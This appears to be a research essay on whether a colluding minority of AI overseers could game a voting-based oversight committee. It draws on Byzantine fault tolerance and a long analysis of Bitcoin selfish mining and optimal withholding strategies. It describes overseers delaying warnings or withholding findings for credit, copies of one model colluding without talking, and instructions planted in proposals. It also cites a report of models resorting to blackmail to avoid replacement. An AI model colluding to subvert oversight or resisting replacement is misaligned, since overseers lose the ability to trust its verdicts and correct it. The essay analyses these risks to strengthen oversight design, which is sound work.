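# Can a colluding minority of AI overseers game a multi-agent oversight scheme?

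## Committees of AI overseers and the assumption of an honest majority

An AI oversight scheme uses some AI systems to check the work of others. The checkers may score an answer, look for flaws in code, or approve an action before it takes effect. Developers use these schemes because human review cannot keep up with software agents. It is slow, and people who face dozens of harmless requests an hour begin to approve them carelessly, as He and Yu point out in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026). A single AI checker is fast, but there is no backup when it fails. Many proposals therefore combine the votes of several checkers by a fixed rule, on the assumption that most of the checkers will be honest. That assumption comes from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines at once, where theorems state how many machines can misbehave before the whole system fails.

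Whether AI systems can police one another at all is disputed. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion becomes harder as the participants grow more numerous and their roles more diverse and adversarial, and that designers can readily arrange these conditions. By contrast, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity could not get a clever arrangement of opposing AIs right on the first try. Both sides are considering wholesale collusion, but a committee may also fail less dramatically, when most members are honest and a few act together for gain.

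### Nine overseers and a quorum of five

Suppose an AI agent administers a company's servers. Before it can take an action, such as deleting old backups or opening a port in a firewall, it must send the proposal and its reasons to nine AI systems. Each votes to approve or reject, and the action runs if five approve. He and Yu built a similar prototype, which sends an agent's proposed infrastructure changes to a panel of AI validators drawn from different model families and assigned roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Across 500 scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3% with the panel, with a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. The safety figures exclude scenarios that the experimenters classed as ambiguous, where a few votes matter most.

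Each of the nine is an *overseer*, an AI system whose job is to check, score or approve the work of another AI system. Together they form a *committee*, a group whose votes or reports are combined by a fixed rule. A member's *power* is its share of whatever the rule counts. Here the rule counts votes, so each overseer has a power of 1/9; elsewhere it might count money put at stake, or capacity to produce reviews. A *coalition* is a set of overseers that act on a common plan. They may have agreed on the plan, or they may be copies of one model that arrive at it without communicating. The letter α stands for a coalition's power. A coalition of four of the nine overseers has α = 4/9, or about 0.44, and is the largest minority possible in this committee.

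The *quorum* is the number of votes a decision needs, here five. *Safety* means that no bad action runs, and *liveness* means that good actions run in time. Raising the quorum improves safety but weakens liveness. A quorum of nine would make bad approvals rare, but any one overseer could stop all work. With a quorum of one, a single overseer could approve any action.

*Strategic deviation* means departing from the prescribed behaviour to gain an advantage. Suppose overseers must report flaws at once, but one finds a flaw on Monday and waits until Friday, when reporting it will earn more credit. That overseer has not malfunctioned and is not trying to do damage.

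### Honest, Byzantine and self-interested members

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, sorted the members of a distributed system into three classes. Altruistic members, called honest from here on, follow the protocol exactly, even when deviating would benefit them. Byzantine members may do anything, including lying and colluding, whether or not it benefits them. Rational, or self-interested, members deviate if and only if doing so raises their net benefit. Honest members, in this sense, can still be wrong. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe validators that sign correctly, answer on time and never vote twice, but still approve an invalid change. Members that share a model may make this mistake together.

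A Byzantine guarantee covers members that deviate in any way, including for profit, but only up to some maximum number of them, usually written f. Nothing limits how many members would find a deviation profitable. Aiyer and colleagues rejected the purely Byzantine model because a bound on faults is untenable where every member may gain by departing from the protocol. In the committee of nine, suppose that careful reading takes computing time and that a vote earns the same credit whether or not the overseer has read carefully. One overseer that votes without reading does little harm. But all nine have the same reason to skip the reading, and if they all do, five approvals give no evidence about what was approved.

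Conversely, a scheme in which no one gains by deviating can still let a deviator harm the others. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2; anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who remain then get 0. No one gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so self-interest gives no one a reason to leave. But if a single member leaves for some other reason, or by malfunction, all the others get 0. Halpern calls the first property, that deviators do not gain, *resilience*, and the second, that the others do not suffer, *immunity*.

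Coalitions add a further difficulty because the usual test of stability, the Nash equilibrium, only rules out gains by a player who deviates alone. In another of Halpern's games, every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. When everyone is choosing 0, a player who switches alone therefore loses, but two who switch together double their payoffs. Aiyer and colleagues assumed that self-interested members do not collude and counted any that do as Byzantine, so the limit f applies again.

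More recently, Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026) drop that assumption in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*. They study blockchain committees in which up to a third of the members are Byzantine and all the rest seek profit and may collude or take bribes. They observe that proofs that assume every member is either honest or Byzantine give no guarantee here. To restore safety, they add at least one honest record-keeper outside the committee, who is always online and whom users consult before accepting a decision.

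### The 3f + 1 rule

The word "Byzantine" comes from a parable in Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals camped around a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, but some are traitors who may tell different things to different colleagues. Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

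*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which made such protocols fast enough for ordinary use, gives a short argument for how large a committee must be to tolerate f dishonest members. A committee of n members must be able to decide after hearing from n − f of them, since the f dishonest members may stay silent. But the silent members may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of those that answered may be lying. Honest answers must still outnumber false ones, so n − 2f > f, which gives n > 3f. The smallest such committee has 3f + 1 members and decides by quorums of 2f + 1.

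A committee of four, with at most one Byzantine member and a quorum of three, illustrates why this works. Suppose that members A, B and C approve "delete the old backup", while B, C and D approve "restore from the old backup". Any two groups of three drawn from the four share at least two members, here B and C. At least one of those two is honest, and an honest member does not approve two conflicting actions, so the two actions cannot both be approved. In general, with at most f Byzantine members among 3f + 1, two quorums of 2f + 1 share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members, so at least one shared member is honest. A committee of three with a quorum of two lacks this guarantee, because the quorums {A, B} and {B, C} share only B, who may be Byzantine.

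By the same calculation, two groups of five in the committee of nine may share only one member, who could be Byzantine. Nine members can tolerate f = 2, but any two quorums must then share at least three members, so a quorum needs at least six. (Seven would also work, since seven members remain if two fall silent.) Under the classical rule, the committee therefore withstands a coalition with α = 2/9, not 4/9.

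A trusted vote counter makes the quorum of five workable. If one reliable program collects every vote and announces the result, no overseer can tell different colleagues different things, and four bad members cannot carry or block a proposal by themselves. Without the counter, a committee generally needs more members to withstand the same number of bad ones. Halpern reports a theorem on when members can replace a trusted go-between just by exchanging messages, even if k members collude for gain and t behave arbitrarily. If members don't know what the others want, the general condition is n > 3k + 3t, where n is the number of members. A committee of nine can then withstand at most two such members in total.

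However, the counter does not make the result correct. Lamport and colleagues remark that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but not for oversight, where honest overseers may well split because a proposal's flaw is well hidden. If a coalition of four approves a harmful action, the action runs if even one of the five honest members mistakenly approves it.

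Safety also means less in the classical literature than it does here. For Castro and Liskov, it means that the replicated system behaves like one machine that carries out one operation at a time. They note that a faulty user can still write garbage into a shared file. The protocol ensures only that everyone sees the same contents.

### The rule applied to AI modules

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to carry the rule over directly. In place of one AI system, 3f + 1 modules receive the same input, each proposes an output, and the system acts only on an output that a quorum supports. To survive one bad module it needs four, and three must agree. The votes may go to a dedicated voting program, or the modules may run Castro and Liskov's protocol among themselves, with a leader that proposes an output and is replaceable if the others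 do not confirm it. The cost is plain: tolerating a single fault takes four times the computation.

One of their examples has five modules, at most one of them faulty, and releases an action after "at least 3 (or 4)" approvals. Only a quorum of four guarantees that any two approving groups have an honest module in common. Two groups of three may share only the faulty module, while two groups of four share at least three modules, at least two of them honest.

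The proposal depends heavily on the modules being independent. Castro and Liskov had already assumed that machines fail independently, and advised using different software, passwords and administrators to make that assumption hold. deVadoss and Artzt ask for different architectures, training data and vendors, and for isolation, so that a module can affect the outcome only through its vote. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if one flaw can make more than f modules faulty at once, and that modules with a shared bias may consistently agree on a bad decision.

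They assume very little about motive and treat a deceptive module as one more Byzantine fault, which the others will outvote. This is a cautious way to treat any one module, and stricter than some other designs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for business software, treats model errors as incorrect but not adversarial, so it needs only 2f + 1 agents. Under that assumption, nine overseers could tolerate four bad members instead of the two allowed under the Byzantine assumption, even though the models are the same. But neither design accounts for what a module stands to gain, so neither can predict how many modules would deviate if they benefited from it.

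### What an overseer could gain

All of this can happen even if current models have no desires, as long as their behaviour responds to incentives. Ordinary training and selection can both create these incentives. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If an operator keeps the overseers with the most credited findings and retires the rest, those that remain will be good at collecting credit.

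Some designs already include credit. In *TRUST* (2025), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of language models, voters earn a reward for a correct vote and risk a penalty for a wrong one. The incentive analysis covers only the human voters. It omits the language models that vote, on the ground that their votes are verifiable and "hence always correct", so it doesn't cover any member of a committee made up entirely of language models.

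Continued deployment is another possible payoff. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents may have information that bears on their own payoffs and not share it with the people they serve. It cites a 2025 Anthropic report in which models from every developer tested at least sometimes resorted to harmful insider behaviour, such as blackmail, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The finding shows that such behaviour can be elicited, but not that an overseer would act this way in ordinary use.

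An overseer may also favour a particular verdict because it is a copy of the agent it reviews, or because an outsider has planted instructions in the proposal, a threat that He and Yu list for their own validators. In either case, an observer can study the overseer's behaviour without determining its goals. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) takes this approach in a simulated trading firm, where two language-model traders receive private signals that are right 70% of the time and choose whether to share them. The simulator records withholding whenever a trader does not share a signal that would have raised the firm's value.

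### The question, and how much of it is already answered

Suppose a coalition's power is well under one half. Whether it can gain by deviating from the procedure is a separate question from how much its deviation harms oversight. A coalition might collect undeserved credit while every decision stays sound, or it might gain by delaying a warning until after the harmful action has run. The possibility of such gains is worth taking seriously because *Majority is not Enough* (2013), by Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer, showed that a minority of Bitcoin miners can earn more than its share by choosing when to reveal finished work.

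As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to apply that result to committees of AI overseers. Work on applying the Byzantine results is well under way. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of language models against the one-third limit and found that on school mathematics problems they often stayed correct beyond it, in most network layouts with as many as six malicious members out of seven. This finding is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible adversary, since a model that can solve a problem itself relies less on its neighbours' votes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points to a weakness in an earlier scheme that weights answers by self-reported confidence, which is that the scheme depends on dishonest agents reporting their confidence honestly. That comes close to an argument about incentives,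 but the remedy, letting the receiver judge confidence, still comes from the theory of faults. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the related research into four literatures, none of which is on profit-seeking deviation.

Other work examines the incentives to collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) adapts tools that human institutions use against cartels, including fines, leniency for whistleblowers and audits. *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) studies coalitions of blockchain validators that prolong their rounds for reward, and derives conditions under which many members would do better to leave the coalition. It shows that manipulating timing can be profitable outside mining, though its validators order transactions rather than judge work. The broad survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and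 colleagues, 2026) devotes half its length to what blockchain methods can do for AI, with headings such as infrastructure, governance and the integrity of computation, but none for strategic behaviour by AI overseers. The work that the Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund, listed in its *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, still includes methods to detect collusion and tests of whether groups of agents can subvert oversight.

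## How selfish mining lets a minority earn more than its share

Bitcoin keeps its records without a fixed committee. Anyone may take part, and a participant's power is its share of the total computing capacity devoted to the task. Until 2013 most people believed that the system paid participants in proportion to that power, so a minority had nothing to gain by breaking the rules. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Selfish mining*, a reference page for developers, someone had publicly described the flaw in 2010. *Majority is not Enough* named the deviation selfish mining and showed when it is profitable.

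### Blocks, ties and difficulty

The participants, called *miners*, gather transactions into *blocks*. To complete a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by trial and error, so a miner with 30% of the computing power completes about 30% of the blocks. Each block refers to the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. The miner who completes a block receives new coins and transaction fees, but only if the block stays in the chain.

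Sometimes two miners extend the same block, and the chain splits into two branches. Miners follow the longest branch they know of. They discard the blocks on the shorter branch, and the finders of those blocks earn nothing. If the branches are equally long, each miner works on the one it heard of first, and the next block breaks the tie. Accidental splits occurred only about once every 60 blocks in 2013, because a block takes ten minutes to find but seconds to spread.

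Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle to keep a pace of one block every ten minutes. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) explains that the adjustment comes after every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks. If they take longer, the puzzle becomes proportionally easier. The software counts only blocks in the chain, so this happens whether miners have left or their blocks have dropped out of the chain.

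### The strategy, event by event

Miners often join a *pool*, which combines their work and divides the rewards. Eyal and Sirer consider a single pool, with power α below one half, that acts as a coalition. All other miners are honest and publish each block as soon as they find it. The pool practises *withholding*, which means keeping back finished blocks to release later. Its choices depend on its lead, the number of blocks by which its hidden branch exceeds the public one.

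When the pool has no lead, everyone mines on top of the same block. If an honest miner finds the next block (probability 1 − α), everyone, including the pool, moves on to it, and the honest miners have earned one block. If the pool finds it (probability α), the pool keeps the block secret and starts mining on top of it with a lead of 1.

A lead of 1 is the only risky position. If the pool finds another block, its lead grows to 2. But if an honest miner finds one first, the pool publishes its hidden block at once, and the network has two branches of equal length. There are three ways for the next block to settle the tie:

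1. The pool extends its own block (probability α). It keeps two blocks, and the honest block drops out.
2. An honest miner extends the pool's block (probability γ(1 − α)). The pool keeps one block and the honest miners keep one.
3. An honest miner extends the honest block (probability (1 − γ)(1 − α)). The honest miners keep two blocks, and the pool loses its own.

Here γ is the *tie share*, the fraction of honest mining power used to build on the pool's version when two versions are equally long.

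With a lead of 2, the pool is sure to keep its blocks. When an honest miner finds a block, the pool publishes both of its own, everyone switches to its branch because it is one block longer, and the lead returns to 0. With a lead of 3 or more, each block the honest miners find shortens the lead by only one, and the pool reveals its oldest hidden block in response. Because the pool is a minority, the honest miners will eventually cut its lead from 2 to 1. The pool then publishes everything, and all the honest blocks found in the meantime are discarded.

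In an example from *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2020), the pool finds three blocks in a row, the honest miners find one, the pool finds another, and the honest miners find two more. The pool then publishes its four blocks, which all enter the chain, and all three honest blocks drop out.

### How often each lead occurs

These positions form a *state machine*, a system that is always in one of a list of states and moves between them with fixed probabilities. The states are the pool's possible leads, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus 0′ for the tie. When the pool finds a block, its lead grows by one, except in the tie. When honest miners find a block, state 0 stays the same, state 1 becomes the tie, state 2 drops to 0, and any higher lead shrinks by one. The tie always returns to state 0.

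Write p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on for the fraction of the time, counted in blocks found, that the system spends at each lead. It reaches state 1 only from state 0, by a pool find, and leaves it at the next block whoever finds that block. Hence p₁ = αp₀. It reaches the tie only from state 1, by an honest find, so p₀′ = (1 − α)p₁. For higher leads, the system must rise above a lead of k as often as it falls back, which gives αpₖ = (1 − α)pₖ₊₁ for every k from 1 up. Each further block of lead is therefore rarer by a factor of α/(1 − α), or 3/7 for a pool with 30% of the power. Since the fractions must add up to 1,

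p₀ = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α² + 2α³).

From here the threshold follows by comparing losses. The pool loses a block only when a tie ends in the third way. As a fraction of all the blocks it finds, this comes to

(1 − γ)(1 − α)²p₀.

The honest miners lose a block when a tie ends in either of the other ways, and whenever they find one while the pool leads by 2 or more. As a fraction of the blocks they find, this comes to

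αp₀ [α + γ(1 − α) + α/(1 − 2α)].

Withholding raises the pool's share of the chain exactly when the pool's fraction is the smaller of the two. The p₀ cancels, and the condition simplifies to

α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

The right-hand side is the *profit threshold*, the share of mining power above which selfish mining earns more than honest mining. It is 1/3 when no honest miner builds on the pool's block in a tie (γ = 0) and 1/4 when half of them do. It is zero when all of them do (γ = 1), because the pool then never loses a block.

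For the size of the gain, Eyal and Sirer add up the rewards in each state and divide the pool's total by everyone's. The pool's share of the chain is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

Their simulation of 1,000 equal miners matched the formula. Researchers have since found other withholding strategies that earn more, so the threshold applies only to this strategy.

### A pool with 30% of the power

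With α = 0.30 and γ = 0.5, the system spends 57.6% of the time with no lead, 17.3% at a lead of 1, 12.1% in a tie, 7.4% at a lead of 2, and 5.6% at higher leads. Out of every 1,000 blocks that miners find, the pool finds 300 and keeps about 258, while the honest miners find 700 and keep about 531. The pool loses 14% of its blocks and the honest miners lose 24% of theirs, about 212 blocks in total, so the pool ends up with 258 of the 788 surviving blocks, or 32.7%.

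With γ = 0, the same pool would have done better to stay honest:

| Pool's power (α) | Tie share (γ) | All blocks lost | Honest miners' blocks lost | Pool's blocks lost | Pool's share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 21.2% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 32.7% |
| 30% | 0 | 21.2% | 18.2% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| 40% | 0 | 29.5% | 39.3% | 14.8% | 48.4% |

The total loss in the first two rows is the same because every tie discards exactly one block, and γ affects only whose block is lost. At 30% the pool needs γ above 1/4 to profit. At 40% it profits even if it loses every tie that an honest miner settles, because it so often gets two blocks ahead.

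*Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, a post on a Bitcoin developers' forum, checks the γ = 0 case with a simulation in which blocks take time to spread. A miner with 40% of the power ended up with 46.9% of the chain, compared with 48.4% under the formula, and the threshold was between 36% and 37% instead of 33.3%. So the formula's threshold is probably somewhat too low for a real network in which the pool has no advantage in ties.

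### The gain arrives late

The pool in the worked example gets a larger share of a shorter chain, but at first it earns fewer blocks than it would by mining honestly. Honest mining would bring it 43.2 blocks a day, 30% of Bitcoin's target of 144. Once it starts withholding blocks, it keeps only 37.1 a day, and the other miners fall from 100.8 to 76.4.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, proved that no strategy can beat honest mining before the difficulty adjusts. A miner cannot be paid for more blocks than it finds, and hiding blocks does not make it find them faster. They criticise earlier work for measuring success by relative revenue, the pool's share of the chain, rather than by revenue per unit of time, which is what matters to a business. A miner's daily costs are the same whether or not it publishes, so a strategy that only reduces everyone's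 output lowers its profit.

The difficulty adjustment makes the strategy profitable. Since a fifth of all blocks drop out, the first 2,016 surviving blocks take 17.8 days instead of 14. The software responds as if computing capacity had fallen and makes the puzzle about 21% easier. The chain again grows by 144 blocks a day, and the pool's 32.7% share gives it 47.1 of them. From then on, its larger share also means more blocks per day, 3.9 more than it would earn by mining honestly. It needs another 28 days to make up the 108 blocks it gave up before the adjustment, so it breaks even about 46 days after it started.

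A pool takes longer to break even when its share of the power is closer to the threshold. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate that a pool with 10% of the power and γ = 0.9, where the threshold is 8.3%, eventually gets 10.2% of the chain but needs ten weeks to break even. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) models a pool the size of a real one, with 29% of the power, whose early loss also turns into a gain within weeks. The standard account of the strategy now includes this delay, for instance in *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (2025).

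*Selfish Mining Re-Examined* (Negy, Rizun and Sirer, 2020) describes a pool that withholds blocks until the difficulty falls, mines honestly through the next, easier period, and then starts again. In the paper's simulations, such a pool earns more than it would by always mining honestly if it has more than 37% of the mining power, even under the assumptions least favourable to it. Although the pool collects its profit while mining honestly, that profit still comes from the difficulty adjustment, because its earlier withholding lowered the difficulty. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco put the threshold for this strategy at 36.5% when γ = 0, and show that withholding all the time earns more wherever the strategy is profitable.

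They also think the delay explains why no miner had adopted the strategy by 2020. A miner would have to accept several weeks of losses and assume that nothing else would change, but an easier puzzle might attract new miners and push the difficulty back up. This protection is specific to how Bitcoin pays miners. If an operator divided a fixed weekly budget of credit among AI overseers by their share of accepted findings, an overseer with a larger share would get more credit in the first week.

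### What determines the tie share

In a tie, the pool seems to be at a disadvantage, because it publishes only after it has heard of the rival block. Eyal and Sirer argue that it can make up for this with zero-power nodes, which are computers that join the network and pass on messages but do no mining. When such a node hears of an honest block, it ignores it and spreads the pool's block instead. With enough of them, the pool's block reaches most miners first. These nodes cost little, and by this argument γ could approach 1 under the rules of 2013, which would bring the threshold close to zero. (If miners chose between tied branches at random, γ would be 1/2.)

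However, γ cannot be exactly 1. Back (2013), in *comments on selfish-mining model*, pointed out that the miner who found the rival block will not abandon it, and that a few large pools found most of the blocks. If the selfish pool has 30% of the power and seven honest pools have 10% each, whichever honest pool finds the rival block stays with it, so γ is at most 6/7. The threshold is then at least 1/9, which is still far below one half. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco add that γ cannot be constant, since it depends on the timing of each discovery. Eyal and Sirer treat it as constant because their state machine requires fixed probabilities.

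A pool with more than a third of the mining power profits from selfish mining even if it has no special position in the network and every honest miner rejects its block in every tie. *faq selfish mining* (2013) stresses this point on Hacking Distributed, the blog where Eyal and Sirer answered their critics.

### Would the pool grow into a majority?

Eyal and Sirer predicted that a profitable pool would grow until it controlled Bitcoin. In the worked example, pool members earn 1.09 times what their power would bring if everyone were honest, while outsiders earn 0.96 times as much, so an outsider who wants more income should join. Members should welcome newcomers, because with 35% of the power they would earn 1.19 times the honest amount. Once the pool has more than half the power, it can ignore everyone else's blocks and take all the rewards, so it has no more reason to admit anyone.

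Members of a selfish mining pool earn more per unit of power as the pool grows, but the original proof of this was flawed. Eyal and Sirer inferred it from the fact that the pool's revenue rises by more than one unit for each unit of power added. That condition is too weak, because if members already earn 1.5 per unit of power and a newcomer adds 1.2, the average falls. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco showed that the average does always rise. But they reject the conclusion that miners will therefore join, because miners can join a withholding pool for its profits only if they know about it, and by then the whole network knows too and will probably respond.

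In *Why the Cornell paper on Bitcoin mining is important*, Narayanan and Miller (2013) separate the prediction of a takeover from the weaker claim that miners who withhold blocks earn more than their fair share. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and most of the early criticism addressed the takeover prediction.

Computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin isn't so broken after all* that members would cheat the pool. A member could avoid wasting blocks by working for the pool while it was ahead and for the honest side otherwise. If all members did this, the pool would collapse. Hacking Distributed's *Response to Fairweather Mining* (2013) replied that pools pay members for effort, which they prove by submitting near-solutions to the puzzle, and not for the blocks found while a member is present.

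That reply seems insufficient. In the worked example, the pool keeps 86% of the blocks it finds and pays its members accordingly. A miner who works alone and openly while the pool has no lead keeps every block he finds. So a member who can see that the lead is 0 earns more by leaving temporarily, even if the pool pays strictly by effort. Secrecy is a better defence for the pool. Nicholas Weaver, commenting under Felten's post, noted that a pool can hand out puzzles without revealing which block they extend, and a member who does not know the lead cannot time a defection. A coalition of AI overseers might not need such secrecy if its members are copies of one model with no separate payoffs.

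Others doubted that miners would join. Vitalik Buterin, then technical editor of *Bitcoin Magazine*, said they had a greater interest in preserving the value of their coins and equipment. Hacking Distributed's *Altruism Among Capitalists?* (2013) answered that counterfeiters print money even though doing so undermines the currency. This shows that some people will take the short-term profit, but a takeover requires miners with half of the mining power to do so. Gavin Andresen, Bitcoin's lead developer, promised to urge miners to leave any large pool that tried the strategy. Hacking Distributed's *response to feedback on selfish mining* (2013) welcomed his promise but objected that a robust currency should not need anyone to intervene.

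The model also contains only one withholding pool. Eyal and Sirer showed that withholding beats honesty when everyone else is honest, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium. They acknowledged that they had not shown withholding to be the best strategy regardless of what others do. An outsider who wants the pool's extra earnings might start a rival pool instead of joining, and the formulas above do not cover that case.

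*Majority is not Enough* allows that some miners are altruistic and will never join a selfish pool, however much it pays. Enough of them would keep any such pool below the threshold. They would need two thirds of the power if γ = 0, three quarters if γ = 1/2, and nearly all of it if γ is close to 1. Eyal and Sirer conjecture that altruists hold less than two thirds, since mining is open to anyone and pays money, but they don't measure this. Preventing a takeover requires fewer altruists than preventing the profit. If altruists hold 60% of the power and γ = 0, a pool of everyone else has 40%, which is too little to control the chain but enough to collect 48.4% of the rewards for as long as the altruists keep mining honestly.

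## How to compute the lowest share at which deviation pays

The profit threshold for selfish mining applies only to that strategy, and a smaller pool might profit from another one. To call a protocol secure below a given share, an analyst has to show that no strategy open to the coalition is profitable, and there are too many strategies to check one at a time.

Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, showed how a computer can search all of a coalition's possible strategies at once. The analyst lists the situations that can arise, the coalition's choices in each, the chance events and the rewards. The computer then finds the best choice in every situation and the smallest share α at which the best strategy earns more than honesty. The procedure works for any protocol that can be described this way.

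### The mining game as a decision process

The form is called a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step the decision-maker is in some state and picks an action. Chance then determines the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

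In mining, the state records how many blocks the pool (a) and the honest miners (h) have found since their branches split. It also records whether a tie is in progress or the pool could start one. Under Bitcoin's rules the pool can do so only just after an honest find, with a rival block ready to send. The chance event is the next block, which the pool finds with probability α. After each block, the pool chooses one of four actions:

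| Action | When possible | What happens | Blocks credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Always | The pool drops its branch and joins the public one | h to the honest miners |
| Override | a > h | The pool publishes h + 1 blocks, and everyone switches to them | h + 1 to the pool |
| Match | a ≥ h, just after an honest find | The pool publishes h blocks and creates a tie | h to the pool if an honest miner extends its branch next |
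| Wait | Always | The pool keeps mining in secret | None yet |

Selfish mining is one policy in this model. The attacker adopts whenever it is behind, matches when each side has one block, overrides when its lead has shrunk to one, and otherwise waits.

To find the best policy, the computer starts with a guess at the value of each state. It then recalculates each value as the reward from the best available action plus the average value of the states that may follow, and repeats this until the values settle.

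### Why a share of rewards needs a transformation

Standard methods for solving these models maximise a sum of rewards, but the pool wants to maximise its share of the chain. That share is a ratio, so it cannot be calculated by adding up separate rewards from each step. When an honest block drops out, the rise in the pool's share depends on all the other blocks in the chain.

Sapirshtein and colleagues get around this by guessing the best achievable share, ρ, and subtracting ρ from the pool's reward for every block that enters the chain, whoever found it. Each of the pool's own blocks then adds 1 − ρ, and each honest block subtracts ρ. These amounts can be summed, and the total is positive exactly when the pool's share exceeds ρ.

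The pool with 30% of the power in the earlier example kept 258 blocks while the honest miners kept 531. With ρ = 0.30, its total is 0.70 × 258 − 0.30 × 531 = 21.3, which is positive, so its share of the kept blocks is above 30%. With ρ = 0.327, the total is zero, because 32.7% is its actual share.

The computer solves the model for a trial share ρ. If the best policy has a positive total, a higher share is possible, so the computer raises ρ; if the total is negative, it lowers ρ. Each trial halves the remaining range, so twenty trials locate the best share to within one millionth of the starting range.

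Finding the profit threshold requires testing only one value of ρ for each α. When ρ = α, honest mining breaks even, so deviation is profitable if and only if some policy ends with a positive total. The threshold is the smallest α for which such a policy exists.

Branches can grow without limit, but a computer can only handle a finite list of states, so Sapirshtein and colleagues cap the branches, typically at 75 blocks, and solve two versions of the problem. The first forces the pool to give up at the cap, which understates what it can earn. The second pays the pool more at the cap than it could have earned by continuing. A claim of security rests on the second version. If deviation earns less than honest mining even there, honest mining is the pool's best policy at that α.

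### How much the best policy gains

The optimal policy is only slightly better than selfish mining. With γ = 0 and one third of the mining power, a selfish miner just breaks even, while the optimal policy yields 33.7% of the chain. With 47.5% of the power, the optimal policy yields 80.2%, compared with 78.3% for selfish mining. At higher values of γ, the two policies have the same threshold, but a pool above it still earns more with the optimal policy.

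Most of the improvement comes from giving up later. With 35% of the mining power and γ = 0, a pool that has one block keeps going against two honest blocks and gives up against three. With four blocks it keeps going even against six, because it has more to lose. The optimal policy also creates ties more often.

The method can also test a proposed fix. Eyal and Sirer had suggested that honest miners choose at random between tied branches, which sets γ to 1/2 and gives a threshold of 25% by their formula. Sapirshtein and colleagues found a policy that is profitable under this rule for a pool with a share above 23.21%. The random rule lets a pool create a tie even if it had no block ready when the honest block appeared, so it has more chances to catch up. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* gives 23.21% as the threshold for optimal selfish mining in general, but the figure applies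 only to this tie rule.

A coalition can do nearly as well without solving the model. According to *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, a "stubborn" variant of selfish mining, which holds out under conditions fixed in advance, comes within 0.01 of the optimal share. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025) applies a related method to the way Ethereum, another blockchain, generates shared random numbers. The optimal policy there earns only slightly more than one that just maximizes the immediate reward. Designers should therefore not rely on the difficulty of solving the model to protect them.

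### Proving that honesty is best

Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo (2026), in *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining*, replace the numerical solution with a proof. They assign each state a nonnegative number, set to zero at the start, that acts as a limit on how much more than its fair share a miner can still expect to collect from that state. If, for every action in every state, the expected surplus from the next step plus the limit in the following state never exceeds the current limit, then no policy can beat honesty in the long run. A computer can search for suitable numbers by linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear inequalities.

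A separate calculation gives an upper bound on the threshold. Sakurai and colleagues use two tie shares, one for ties that the deviating miner reaches by catching up and one for ties in which the honest miners catch up with it. For every combination of these shares, the upper and lower bounds are less than 0.001 apart, whereas earlier theoretical work had left a gap between 30.8% and 45.5%.

If every miner's share is below the threshold, none gains by deviating while the others stay honest. A coalition must count as one miner, so two pools with 20% each that act together must be compared with the threshold as a single miner with 40%.

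### With communication delays, the threshold is zero

The results so far assume that every block reaches everyone before anyone finds the next one. Sapirshtein and colleagues show that when messages take time to arrive, every miner has some profitable deviation, however little mining power it has.

The reason is that delays sometimes split the chain by accident. Suppose such a split leaves an honest pool one block behind, with k − 1 blocks against k. If it adopts the public branch, as the rules require, the honest miners get k blocks, which costs the pool ρk in the transformed reward. Instead it could make one attempt to overtake them, for which it must find the next two blocks. Call the probability of this q; it is slightly below α². Success puts k + 1 of the pool's blocks in the chain, and failure puts in k + 1 honest ones, so the attempt is worth (k + 1)(q − ρ). This is better than −ρk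 when

(k + 1)q > ρ.

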